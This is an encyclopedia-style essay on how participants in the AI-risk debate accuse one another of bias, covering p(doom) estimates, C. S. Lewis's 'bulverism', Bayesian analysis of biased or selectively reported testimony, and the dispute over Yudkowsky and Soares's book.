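# Accusations of bias in the debate over AI risk

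## What an accusation of bias is, and who makes them about AI risk

People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often try to explain one another's opinions as well as answer them. Some who fear a catastrophe attribute their opponents' calm to complacency or wishful thinking. Some opponents attribute the fear to an apocalyptic temperament, or to the money and attention that frightening predictions bring in. Both are accusing the other side of bias, because they name a cause of the other person's belief and imply that it has distorted the belief.

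The belief in question concerns AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably lasting catastrophe. People dispute whether such a catastrophe could happen, how likely it is and how soon it might come. Someone may think it quite likely but a century away, or may expect very powerful machines within five years and not worry about them.

Much of the debate over likelihood uses the term p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in online forums and spread widely in 2023. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a range of expert estimates: 0 percent for Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist; about 50 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and for the safety researcher Paul Christiano; and almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and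 Roman Yampolskiy, who both write about AI risk.

These numbers are less comparable than they look. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating them. "Doom" may also mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization. Christiano's 50 percent is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI; he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 percent. Hinton has given more than 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20 percent after allowing for what other people think. Critics should find out which question a person was answering before they treat that person's p(doom) as a symptom of bias.

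### The camps

The concerned think AI risk is large enough to warrant strong action now. They include Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern machine learning. Hinton and Bengio give far lower estimates of the risk than Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy do. Skeptics think AI risk is very small, very distant or not useful to plan for, and their reasons vary.

Some critics are skeptics about capabilities, who doubt that present methods will lead to machines able to do such harm or think the missing pieces will take decades. Others put present harms first. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for example, hold that talk of extinction distracts from what companies already do with AI to workers and the public. Technology optimists, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expect AI to become very powerful and the results to be good, so they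 see delay as the greater danger.

An optimist of this kind disagrees with a capability skeptic on the central question of how powerful AI will get, and may be closer to Yudkowsky on that point. An accusation of bias that fits one kind of skeptic can therefore not fit another at all. For example, it would be odd to accuse Andreessen of failing to imagine that AI could transform the world.

The camps also don't neatly match people's jobs or interests. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI as having mentioned p(doom) figures of about 10 to 25 percent, while the companies they ran kept developing AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a simpler split among 111 AI experts, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

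### What bias is, and what it is not

Bias is a disposition to err in a particular direction. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), defines it as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair one by landing heads too often, and a biased referee departs from the norm of impartiality by favoring one team. Kelly thinks the word is a criticism when applied to the referee but not when applied to the coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a separate, uncritical sense of the word. This disagreement doesn't need to be settled for the AI debate, because anyone there who calls an opponent biased means it as a criticism.

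A 2023 review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse draws a more important distinction, between biased processes and biased outcomes, and shows that either can occur without the other. A sample drawn from a single city comes from a biased process, but the outcome is accurate if the city happens to resemble the country. A properly random procedure can also produce a badly skewed result.

One can measure bias in weather forecasts by comparing a long run of predictions with the weather that followed. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because there is no run of cases and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. An accuser must therefore either show that something was wrong with how a person came to a belief, or assume that the accuser's own estimate is correct and treat any difference from it as bias. The second approach is tempting but circular. Someone whose p(doom)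 is 90 percent and someone whose p(doom) is 1 percent will each think the other's figure is so far off that it needs a psychological explanation.

People also mistake several other things for bias. Suppose a forecaster said in 2020 that no computer would perform a certain task before 2040, and a computer performed it in 2025. One wrong forecast is only a mistake. If her other forecasts are too early as often as they are too late, her errors are random. But if nineteen of her twenty forecasts about AI gave dates that were too late, bias becomes a serious hypothesis.

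Even then, the forecaster may have been ignorant rather than biased. Perhaps she had never heard of the methods that made the difference. We can find out by telling her about them, because an ignorant forecaster revises her estimate, while a biased one tends to find a reason why the news does not count.

She may also own shares in a company that stands to lose if the technology arrives early. That is a conflict of interest, which describes her situation rather than her judgment. It makes bias more likely, but people with a stake sometimes judge fairly, and other kinds of bias affect people who have no stake.

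Two people can also disagree, without any bias on either side, because they began from different prior beliefs. Say that one of them starts by giving AI catastrophe a probability of 1 percent and the other starts at 20 percent, and both then learn something that is five times as probable if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not. This factor of five is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. By Bayes's rule, each multiplies the prior odds by it:

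- 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or about 5 percent.
- 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 4, or about 56 percent.

They have treated the evidence identically and are now further apart, in percentage points, than when they began. Someone who was biased in handling evidence would give the same report a lot of weight if it favored their preferred conclusion and little if it did not. A prior may itself be the product of bias, but the gap between two priors does not show that either is biased, let alone which one.

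Finally, some disagreements come from differences in values. Two people may agree that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent but disagree about whether to halt development, because one gives more weight to future generations and the other to patients whom AI-designed drugs might save in the next decade. Neither need be wrong about any fact, so calling one of them biased would be rude and wouldn't explain the disagreement.

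### The parts of an accusation

A bias attribution is the claim that a person or group holds a view because of a named bias. A complete one specifies the person or group, the factor said to distort their judgment, and the direction of the distortion. "AI executives exaggerate the power of their products because they need investors" has all three. Speakers often leave out the direction, and this causes much of the trouble, because the same factor can plausibly work in opposite directions. An executive who needs investors has a motive to call the product powerful and a motive to call it safe. Until someone gives evidence for which motive prevails, we cannot tell from the need for investors whether the executive's p(doom) is too high or too low.

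Giving people's testimony less weight because of a claim that they are biased is a further step. Ballantyne (2015) calls this step debunking in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*.

In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander sorts accusations of bias by grammatical person. People make first-person accusations against themselves, such as "I may be dismissing this because my career depends on it." Second-person accusations are made against the other party in a conversation, and third-person accusations against a group or society at large. Alexander thinks well of the first kind and poorly of the other two. People know their own histories better than a stranger does and have little reason to invent faults in themselves, and when they suspect a bias, they can read the other side. When a stranger accuses them, they can only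 shrug or retaliate.

His main complaint is that people can allege a bias behind any position. For example, supporters of moon colonization may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may suffer from "hidebound Luddite-ism", a disorder he made up to show how easily a bias can be invented. But he considers it fair to point out a bias when doing so adds surprising information, such as that a drug's manufacturer ran the trial, when the accuser can quantify the bias, when a less biased source is available, or when the conversation is private and the people in it trust each other.

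The least useful accusations of bias also come most naturally. People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that this tendency begins in childhood and appears across cultures.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) is a good example of the third-person charge. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy survey skeptics' arguments and classify them by the kind of mistaken thinking behind each, under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". They reserve the word "denialism" for people who dismiss the danger outright. In their introduction they promise to reveal, at least implicitly, the critics' motivations, but they later concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any given skeptic has an ulterior motive. They also answer the arguments. To the remark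 that worrying about advanced AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, they offer the reply that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Readers can judge that reply without any theory of what is wrong with the skeptics' thinking, but the classification depends on such a theory because it assumes that the skeptics are mistaken.

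Four charges recur in the debate. Hype is overstating what AI can do or will soon do, usually to gain money, attention or status. Critics use "doomerism" for belief in AI catastrophe that they attribute to temperament, group culture or apocalyptic habits of thought. Normalcy bias is the tendency to underrate a coming disruption because things have so far gone on as usual. Motivated skepticism is holding unwelcome claims to a stricter standard of evidence than welcome ones. The first two charges are usually made against people concerned about AI risk, who also accuse the AI industry of hype. The last two are usually made against skeptics.

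### Turing and the heads in the sand

Accusations of this sort are nearly as old as the computer. In the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence, Turing (1950) considered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He called the second the "Heads in the Sand" objection: "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so let us hope and believe that they cannot.

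Turing wrote that people seldom openly argue that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful, but that this argument affects most of us who think about the matter. He said we like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, because then it can never lose its commanding position. He expected this feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value the power of thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not consider the argument substantial enough to need refuting. He thought consolation would be more suitable and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

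Turing names every part of a bias attribution: a group (most of us, intellectuals above all), a factor (the wish to remain superior) and a direction (toward denying that machines can think). The passage is milder than most later accusations of this kind, because Turing wrote "us" and so included himself. He also wasn't using the diagnosis to avoid an argument, since the wish he described contained no argument to refute. He answered the mathematical objection, which rests on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems, by replying that nobody had proved human minds to be free of such limits, and he said little about his opponents' psychology.

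Elsewhere in the paper, Turing attributed a mistaken belief to a narrow sample rather than a wish. People say that a machine could never be kind, learn from experience, or do something really new, and he supposed that they generalize from the thousands of machines they have seen, all of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who conclude that everybody speaks English. Present-day accusations of bias divide in the same way. Someone who alleges motivated skepticism attributes the error to a desire, while normalcy bias can arise in a person who has no preference about the outcome but has lived through a quiet stretch of history.

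### What the two sides say when they argue

If accusations of bias fully explained the disagreement, there would be little point in studying what the parties say. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and since revised, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used machines to study what people said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews commonly run two to three hours and have included many leading figures in AI. The latest version of the paper covers episodes 1 to 493, except for two that they could not obtain.

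The researchers used three language models. Two worked separately, summarizing what each guest said about the effects of AI and then breaking the summary into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and the premises that support it. The third compared the two results and either chose one or combined them. The models labeled every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. They also added unstated premises that the argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts. The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic chains on the same topic and looked for where their reasoning first diverged.

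On existential risk, 40.1 percent of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, and 25.7 percent were about forecasts. Truong and colleagues trace most of the difference to whether designers can settle in advance how an advanced system will behave, or whether such systems develop properties that no designer anticipated. They found little disagreement about moral values.

LeCun and Yampolskiy illustrate the split. The models extracted twelve premises from LeCun's interview. He argued that human-level AI will arrive gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that engineers can control behavior through design, and that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements. The models filled in a premise he left unstated, that AI safety will develop as safety did in other complex technologies. He concluded that sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence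 is implausible. Yampolskiy concluded that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic and that nobody could adequately control it. One can investigate whether AI resembles a jet engine in the relevant respect without knowing anything about either man's character.

The percentages deserve some caution. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, let alone of the public. Two doctoral students checked the chains drawn from thirty summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they were judging the models' finished work, and one of the researchers had trained them in the scheme. More seriously, Koçak and Puranam had found in earlier work with another colleague that language models attribute disagreements to causal beliefs somewhat too often, which could have inflated the main result here. Causal beliefs probably still rank above values, but the exact percentages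 may be off.

Truong and colleagues don't claim to explain why the speakers reason as they do. They assume only that the speakers are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere. Their first version, with 1,130 conclusions, did include a comparison by profession that someone could cite in an accusation of bias. Guests from the media and from government were more often pessimistic about AI than academics were, and technology executives were less often pessimistic, although the result for executives was only marginally significant. The difference for executives could be due to their interest in selling AI, their better knowledge of the engineering, or Fridman's choice of which executives to invite. The transcripts cannot separate these explanations.

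## Why explaining a belief does not refute it

If better data showed that technology executives are less pessimistic about AI because they sell it, we would know why they hold their opinion but not whether it is wrong, since a product can be both profitable and safe. The writer C. S. Lewis used the term "bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining why they hold their belief, instead of showing that the belief is wrong.

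### Lewis and Ezekiel Bulver

Lewis published a short essay on the subject in the magazine Time and Tide on 29 March 1941. He read a longer version to Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1944, and the club's journal printed it that June, according to a reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*.

The word "Bulverism" comes from an imaginary person, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he doesn't need to refute anyone, and that he can succeed by assuming his opponent is wrong and explaining the error. The joke depends on the father being right about triangles. His wife's remark could even be true. If boys of his generation learned geometry and girls did not, being a man would have helped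 him reach a correct belief.

*Evading The Issue* (Carson, 1984) recounts two examples that Lewis took from the intellectual fashions of his time. When someone calls Elizabeth I a great queen, a Freudian replies that her admirers have a mother complex. When someone defends economic freedom, a Marxist replies that the defender belongs to the class that free markets enrich. Neither reply gives any information about Elizabeth's reign or about markets. And if complexes and class interests taint all thinking, they taint Freudian and Marxist thinking too.

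Lewis argued that you should prove a person wrong before explaining why they went wrong. Futility Closet, a website of historical curiosities, reprints his example. Lewis has done his accounts and believes that he has a large balance at the bank, and you wonder whether this is wishful thinking. He wrote that you have to work through the sum yourself, because examining his psychology will get you nowhere. If the sum turns out wrong, you can then ask what led him to the mistake.

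Logicians have older names for similar mistakes. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin alone. People also commit it in a claim's favor, as when they trust a remedy because it is ancient. The circumstantial ad hominem is rejecting a claim because of the speaker's situation, such as a job or a shareholding, as in "You would say that, you work for an AI company." Bulverism usually involves one or both of these mistakes. It is also circular, because the bulverist assumes that the opponent is wrong and then offers an explanation of the opponent's belief as if it proved the error.

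### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, with S for a person, p for something S believes and B for a bias, the argument is:

1. S believes p because of B.
2. B does not track the truth about p. It would have led S to believe p whether or not p was true.
3. Therefore, p is false.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If B would have produced the belief whether or not p is true, then S's belief is not evidence for or against p. For example, if B gives S a 90 percent chance of believing p whether p is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, so learning what S believes should leave the odds of p unchanged.

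To conclude that p is false, an accuser needs a stronger second premise, that B makes people more likely to believe p when p is false than when it is true. If B gave people a 60 percent chance of believing p when it is true and a 90 percent chance when it is false, S's belief would multiply the odds of p by two thirds. Some people may be unreliable in this way, but an accuser would have to show it, and pointing to a motive or a temperament does not.

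The argument goes wrong in the same way whichever side uses it. Suppose a safety researcher believes that AI has at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction this century because all her friends believe it and she would hate to lose them. She would therefore have believed it whether or not it was true. By the argument above, her belief is false, so the chance of extinction is below 10 percent.

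An engineer might instead reject p because most of his savings are in the shares of an AI company and he does not like to think of his work as dangerous. These motives would have led him to reject p whether or not it was true. By the same argument, his belief is false, so the chance is at least 10 percent after all. Both of these people could easily exist. Anyone who accepts the argument against one of them has to accept it against the other, and would then have to conclude that p is both true and false.

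### What an accusation of bias can establish

People who accuse others of bias often confuse three conclusions about a claim, namely that it is false, that someone's belief in it is unjustified, and that the person's word is weak evidence for it. The distinction between undercutting and rebutting a claim helps separate them. Undercutting a claim means removing the support for it, while rebutting it means giving a reason to think it false.

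Suppose a thermometer on a balcony reads 30 degrees. If a good thermometer in the shade reads 22, that rebuts the claim that the air is at 30 degrees. If you notice instead that the balcony thermometer hangs in direct sun, that undercuts the claim. You have lost your reason for thinking the air is at 30 degrees, but you have not learned that it is cooler, and on a hot day it might well be 30.

A well-supported accusation of bias undercuts the speaker's word, just as learning that a thermometer hangs in the sun undercuts its reading. It does much less to weaken an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Suppose the engineer who owns shares publishes a proof that a certain program cannot leave its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs). His shares are a reason to read the proof carefully, but a competent reader can check it line by line, and the support for the conclusion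 then comes from the proof.

Whether a person's belief is justified is a separate question from whether their word is good evidence. An old sailor may believe that the sea god warns him of storms by making his knees ache. That is a poor justification, but if his knees really do ache before storms, the other sailors should listen to him. Conversely, an employee of an AI company may have tested a model thoroughly and have excellent grounds for thinking it safe. If outsiders know only that he would lose his bonus if the model failed, and that he might well have called it safe whatever the tests had shown, his word alone should do little to persuade them.

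Accusers also tend to examine the first premise too little. Showing that a person has a bias does not show that the person believes p *because* of it. The researcher in the example may dread losing her friends and also find the technical literature convincing. If she would still accept p after moving to a city where nobody had heard of AI risk, then her friendships do not sustain the belief, even though they push her toward it, as the accuser says.

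### Learning the cause of one's own belief

People sometimes discover that one of their beliefs has an unflattering cause. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) asks how such a discovery should affect the belief. He opens with a harmless case. He believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. His memory is both part of what causes the belief and his reason for holding it.

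Lewis had made a similar point. The comment under the A Pilgrim in Narnia essay quotes him as saying that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. In his account, the bulverist assumes that he alone has reasons for his beliefs and that everyone else's beliefs merely have causes. Carson doubts that reasoning belongs to the chain of natural causes at all, but Lewis's complaint doesn't depend on that. White's memory of the name can be an event in his brain, with its own causes, and still be a good reason to think that Tom has a son.

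Whether "you believe that because..." is a criticism depends on how the sentence ends. The word "just" in White's title makes it a criticism, because it implies that the cause named is the only one and that it is not a reason. Suppose White found out that he had only dreamed the name of Tom's baby, and that nobody had ever told him it. He should then give up his confidence that the child is a boy and return to what he would have thought without the dream, that the chances are about even. He should not conclude that Tom has a girl, since the dream was no guide either way.

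Most discoveries about the causes of beliefs on AI are less clear-cut than this. A student might join a research group where everyone takes AI catastrophe seriously, and come to take it seriously too. She may then realize that she nearly joined a different group, where people laughed at the idea, and that she would probably be laughing with them if she had. Unlike White's dream, her group gave her arguments and evidence, which she still has. But she may wonder whether she finds them convincing only because of the people around her when she first heard them.

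Philosophers disagree about what she should do. Some hold that evidence of a possible distortion in one's thinking is a reason to lower one's confidence, even if one has in fact reasoned well. Others hold that someone who has reasoned well can stand by the result, and White is among those who have argued against the more sweeping demands to lower confidence. Both views have some merit. If any accident in a person's history were enough to unsettle a belief, hardly any belief would survive, because everyone's teachers and reading are partly a matter of luck. But the student can't just check her own reasoning and conclude that it is sound, because a bias that affected the reasoning would probably affect the check too.

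She could ask whether she has a specific reason to think she fell short of her own standards. Perhaps she never read the skeptics' best papers, or accepted a weak argument for catastrophe that she would have rejected if it had supported the opposite conclusion. She can correct those faults by reading the papers and re-examining the argument. The mere fact that she might have joined another group doesn't identify a mistake she can correct.

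That fact does remind her that informed people disagree with her, and their disagreement matters however she came by her own belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of someone who remembers the family piano in the living room, while her sister remembers it in the den. The sister's memory is evidence that the piano was somewhere else, so it rebuts her belief. The skeptical group's opinion could likewise rebut the student's belief, if its members know as much as she does and have thought about the question as carefully.

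### Calling an accusation "bulverism" to avoid it

Lewis chose examples that a listener can check without trusting anybody. A listener who doubts the claim about triangles can draw some, and one who has the account books can redo the sum. But suppose Lewis owes you money, keeps the books locked in his desk, and asks for another month because, he says, his balance is large. You can't do the sum, so you have only his word, and it would be foolish to ignore that he wants the extra month. Anyone who called you a bulverist for mentioning it would be avoiding a fair question.

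Much of the argument about AI risk relies on taking someone's word. When a company announces that an unreleased model passed its internal safety tests, outsiders cannot rerun the tests, so the company's interest in releasing the model is relevant to what they should believe. The same goes for a researcher who warns of danger based on results that nobody else has seen, and for p(doom) figures when people cite them as authority. Someone who argues that AI must be dangerous because Geoffrey Hinton's p(doom) is high is using Hinton's judgment as evidence, which makes it relevant to ask how good that judgment is. If they repeated Hinton's arguments instead, his character would hardly matter. When we have only someone's word, it is reasonable to ask how far signs of bias should lower our trust in it.

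People also misuse Lewis's term when they treat an opponent's bulverism as proof that the opponent is wrong. Bulverism is a bad argument, but a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A skeptic who says only that people worried about AI risk grew up on science fiction has not shown that the risk is small, though it may be.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Lewis's rule is harder to apply when the parties disagree about whether anyone has shown an error. This happened in September 2025, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in the book that building a superintelligent AI would kill everyone on Earth.

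They claim that an AI with strange, alien purposes would not create a future full of flourishing people, because that isn't the most efficient way to fulfill those purposes. They compare this with how humans don't happen to build every house out of a prime number of stones. They say they could end the chapter there, but that over decades they have found that "this bitter pill is often hard for people to swallow".

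In *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?*, posted to the online forum LessWrong on 21 September 2025, the user enfascination objected to Yudkowsky and Soares calling their conclusion a bitter pill. Enfascination argued that rational dialogue starts from the assumption that the audience sincerely wants the truth and can find it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had instead treated doubt as a reluctance to take medicine.

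Cole Wyeth, who wrote the highest-rated reply, answered that no such rule forbids people to point out that someone may be biased. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were being "radically honest" in saying that they expected motivated disagreement, and he noted that they went on to give more detailed arguments. enfascination replied that admirable honesty would have included admitting that the two might be guilty of motivated reasoning too. enfascination's worry was that they expected *only* motivated disagreement and left no room for a reasonable person who was not convinced. Wyeth then offered a milder reading, that the sentence merely marks the end of the main argument and the start of answers to common objections.

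The quoted words are consistent with that reading. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often turn away from their conclusion, but they only hint at the cause, through the metaphor of bitterness. By writing "often", they also stop short of claiming that nobody could reasonably disagree. Still, the metaphor has a drawback, because a reader who comes to agree with them after reading that sentence also has to accept that her earlier doubts were a kind of squeamishness, which people do not like to admit.

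If Lewis's rule concerns only the order of presentation, Yudkowsky and Soares obeyed it. They gave an argument, commented on why people resist it, and then argued further. But Lewis required them to *show* that the doubters are wrong, and the doubters dispute that they did. In the case of the bank balance, both parties can add up the same column of figures. Nobody can check in that way what a superintelligent machine would want, so whether readers think the remark about the pill is justified or premature will depend on whether the argument convinced them. A more useful test is whether the argument depends on the remark. Bulver's mother had no argument apart from her remark, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not use the doubters' reluctance as a premise. Their argument would be the same without the remark, which is at worst discourteous.

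Wyeth asked which strong argument the book had failed to address, and enfascination preferred to leave that for another post. Wyeth thought there was no point in criticizing how the authors treat their doubters without also criticizing their argument. He was only partly right, because one can fault a writer for dismissing doubters unfairly even if the writer's conclusion is true. But the question in the post's title is whether legitimate disagreement exists, and the best way to show that it does is to give an example of it.

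Other critics addressed the argument itself. Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work with AI, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies, and that one of its three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The company argued that Yudkowsky and Soares neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could falsify. If this objection is right, it undercuts the book's case for expecting extinction, although extinction might still be likely for reasons that the book states badly.

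Mechanize has an obvious financial interest in rejecting the book's conclusion, but readers can assess its criticism without considering that interest, by reading the book and looking for the premises. Some people online debated financial motives anyway. One argued that MIRI has an even stronger financial motive for biased reasoning than Mechanize, because Yudkowsky and Soares could not easily use their experience elsewhere. Another replied that their understanding of AI would be worth more than a million dollars a year on the open market. Settling who has the stronger financial motive would not show whether the book's argument is sound.

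A rebuttal by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, is evidence against the suspicion that everyone there regards doubters as insincere. Harms was responding to a critical review by the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. He disagreed with much of the review but recommended it to others, called the reviewer smart and substantive, and said that he was "clearly engaging in good faith".

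## When evidence of bias should change our confidence

Suppose an expert on AI warns you of a danger and you can't check her reasons. Later you learn that she may be biased toward giving warnings. How much your confidence should fall depends on how likely she was to warn you if there was no danger, and you can work out the exact amount with a short calculation.

### What a biased warning is worth

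An unbiased expert might warn of a danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and, because she sometimes makes mistakes, with probability 0.2 if it isn't. Her warning is four times as probable if the danger is real, so its likelihood ratio is 4. If you gave the danger a probability of 10 percent before she spoke, your odds were 1 to 9. Her warning raises them to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31 percent.

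Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that she would warn you whatever she had found, perhaps because her institute lives on public alarm. Otherwise she judges as the unbiased expert does. If the danger is real, she warns with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it isn't, she warns with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and her warning takes you from 10 percent to only about 14 percent. The same sum works for any degree of bias:

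| Chance that she would warn regardless | Likelihood ratio of her warning | Your probability after "danger" | Your probability after "no danger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 25% | 3% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 11% | 3% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% | she never says it |

The third column never drops below 10 percent, because even an expert who is certain to warn leaves your estimate where it started. If you took an expert's warning at face value and then learned of the 50 percent chance that she would have warned regardless, your estimate should fall from 31 percent to 14. This reverses most of the earlier increase because her warning didn't justify it, and is not evidence that the danger is unreal.

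A little bias also weakens a warning more than one might expect. A 10 percent chance that she would warn whether or not there was a danger raises the rate at which she warns of real dangers only from 80 to 82 percent, but it raises her false alarm rate from 20 to 28 percent. The more often she gives false alarms, the less her warning is worth as evidence.

The last column covers an expert who testifies against her own bias. Her bias never leads her to say "no danger", so if she says it, she must be judging honestly. With a 50 percent chance of bias, she says it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it isn't. The ratio is 1/4, the same as for an unbiased expert, and your probability falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent. An engineer might have the opposite bias, with a bonus that gives him a 50 percent chance of calling his product safe whatever the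 evidence. His reassurance lowers your probability only from 10 percent to about 7 percent, while a warning from him raises it to 31 percent.

To use this rule, a listener has to know which way the bias runs. A company's warning about its own product isn't testimony against interest if it also advertises how powerful the product is. The figure of exactly 1/4 also depends on treating bias as either fully present or absent. An expert might instead lower her standard for raising the alarm, so that she warns of 95 percent of real dangers and 50 percent of unreal ones. Her "no danger" would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.5, or 1/10, and would lower your estimate of the probability of danger to about 1 percent, which is further than an impartial expert's reassurance would lower it.

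Bias that a whole group shares has odder effects. Suppose you put the probability of danger at 10 percent, and five unbiased experts, who each err a fifth of the time, judge it independently. If all five warn, your probability should rise to about 99 percent. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some common pressure would make all five warn regardless. All five then warn with probability 0.66 if the danger is real and 0.50 if it isn't, so your probability should rise only to about 13 percent, slightly lower than if you had heard a warning from just one of them. Independent experts with this error rate seldom all agree, so unanimity suggests that the pressure is present. If four warn and one does not, the pressure can't be operating, and your probability should be about 88 percent. Real groups never fit this model exactly, but a dissenter whom the group tolerates can still make the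 majority more credible.

### When the argument is open to inspection

All this assumes that the listener has only the expert's word to go on. In the previous section, a proof that readers could check line by line made its author's shareholding nearly irrelevant. Yudkowsky (2007) explains why in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, using the example of a wet sidewalk. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If you know only that it is night, you should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it is also night adds nothing, because the time mattered only as evidence of whether the sprinkler was running.

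Yudkowsky thinks an expert's opinion is indirect evidence for a claim. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favor, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. When a famous geologist asserts something surprising about rocks, we infer that he has good arguments and that the claim is therefore probably true. If a fourteen-year-old delinquent asserts something equally surprising, we infer very little. But if both then give full technical arguments of equal quality, and the references check out, the geologist is at most slightly more credible. Bias can distort how the arguments affect what an expert says, but a listener who has the arguments doesn't need to infer their quality from the expert's opinion.

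Arguments only help a listener who can follow them, though. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority. A better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging whether a step is sound may take intuitions that come only with decades of practice. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he had made it himself, although he once found an error in one of Jaynes's books, where the algebra showed that Jaynes was wrong. Arguments about what a superintelligent machine would do contain little algebra and many steps that rest on judgment, so we can't ignore who is making them.

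### True evidence that someone has selected

A biased speaker can also mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, without saying anything false. The rule that bias only returns us to the prior then fails, because selected evidence for a claim can make the claim less probable than before.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, gives the example of a coin that favors either heads or tails, landing on the favored side two thirds of the time. You think both biases are equally likely. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If she had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, bringing them to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. But if her policy is to report every head and no tails, the seven flips she left out were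 tails. Three heads and seven tails put the odds that the coin favors heads at 1 to 16, or about 6 percent, so you should be fairly confident that it favors tails, even though everything she reported was true.

You can draw that conclusion only because you know how many flips there were and that she would have mentioned any other heads. Similarly, three anecdotes suggesting that a technology is safe count slightly in favor of its safety if a student finds them in an afternoon, but count against it if they are all a wealthy lobby found in ten years of looking. A listener who mistakes a partisan for an impartial reporter can end up badly wrong. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time will still produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, and someone who wants you to think it favors tails can report only those.

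Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) modeled listeners who consider why a speaker chose a particular piece of evidence. Their model predicts that weak evidence backfires only when people expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them and to pick the strongest evidence available. They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest, and their model fitted the players' judgments better than the alternatives did.

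Selection can happen without anyone planning it. If people in some circle lose friends or promotions by repeating facts that help the other side, honest members will leave some of those facts out, and because they all leave out the same kind, asking more members won't correct the omission. The essay on selective reporting suggests that people who can't avoid filtering should tell listeners what the filter is so that they can allow for it. For instance, someone might say that she collects only cases in which AI systems misbehaved. Her list would then be useful, but not for estimating how often AI systems misbehave.

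### Whether people discount sensibly

*Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner, points out that the reliability of a source plainly matters to how strong an argument is, but that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments don't address it. Textbooks also often list the ad hominem argument as a fallacy, which suggests that people who discount a speaker are reasoning badly.

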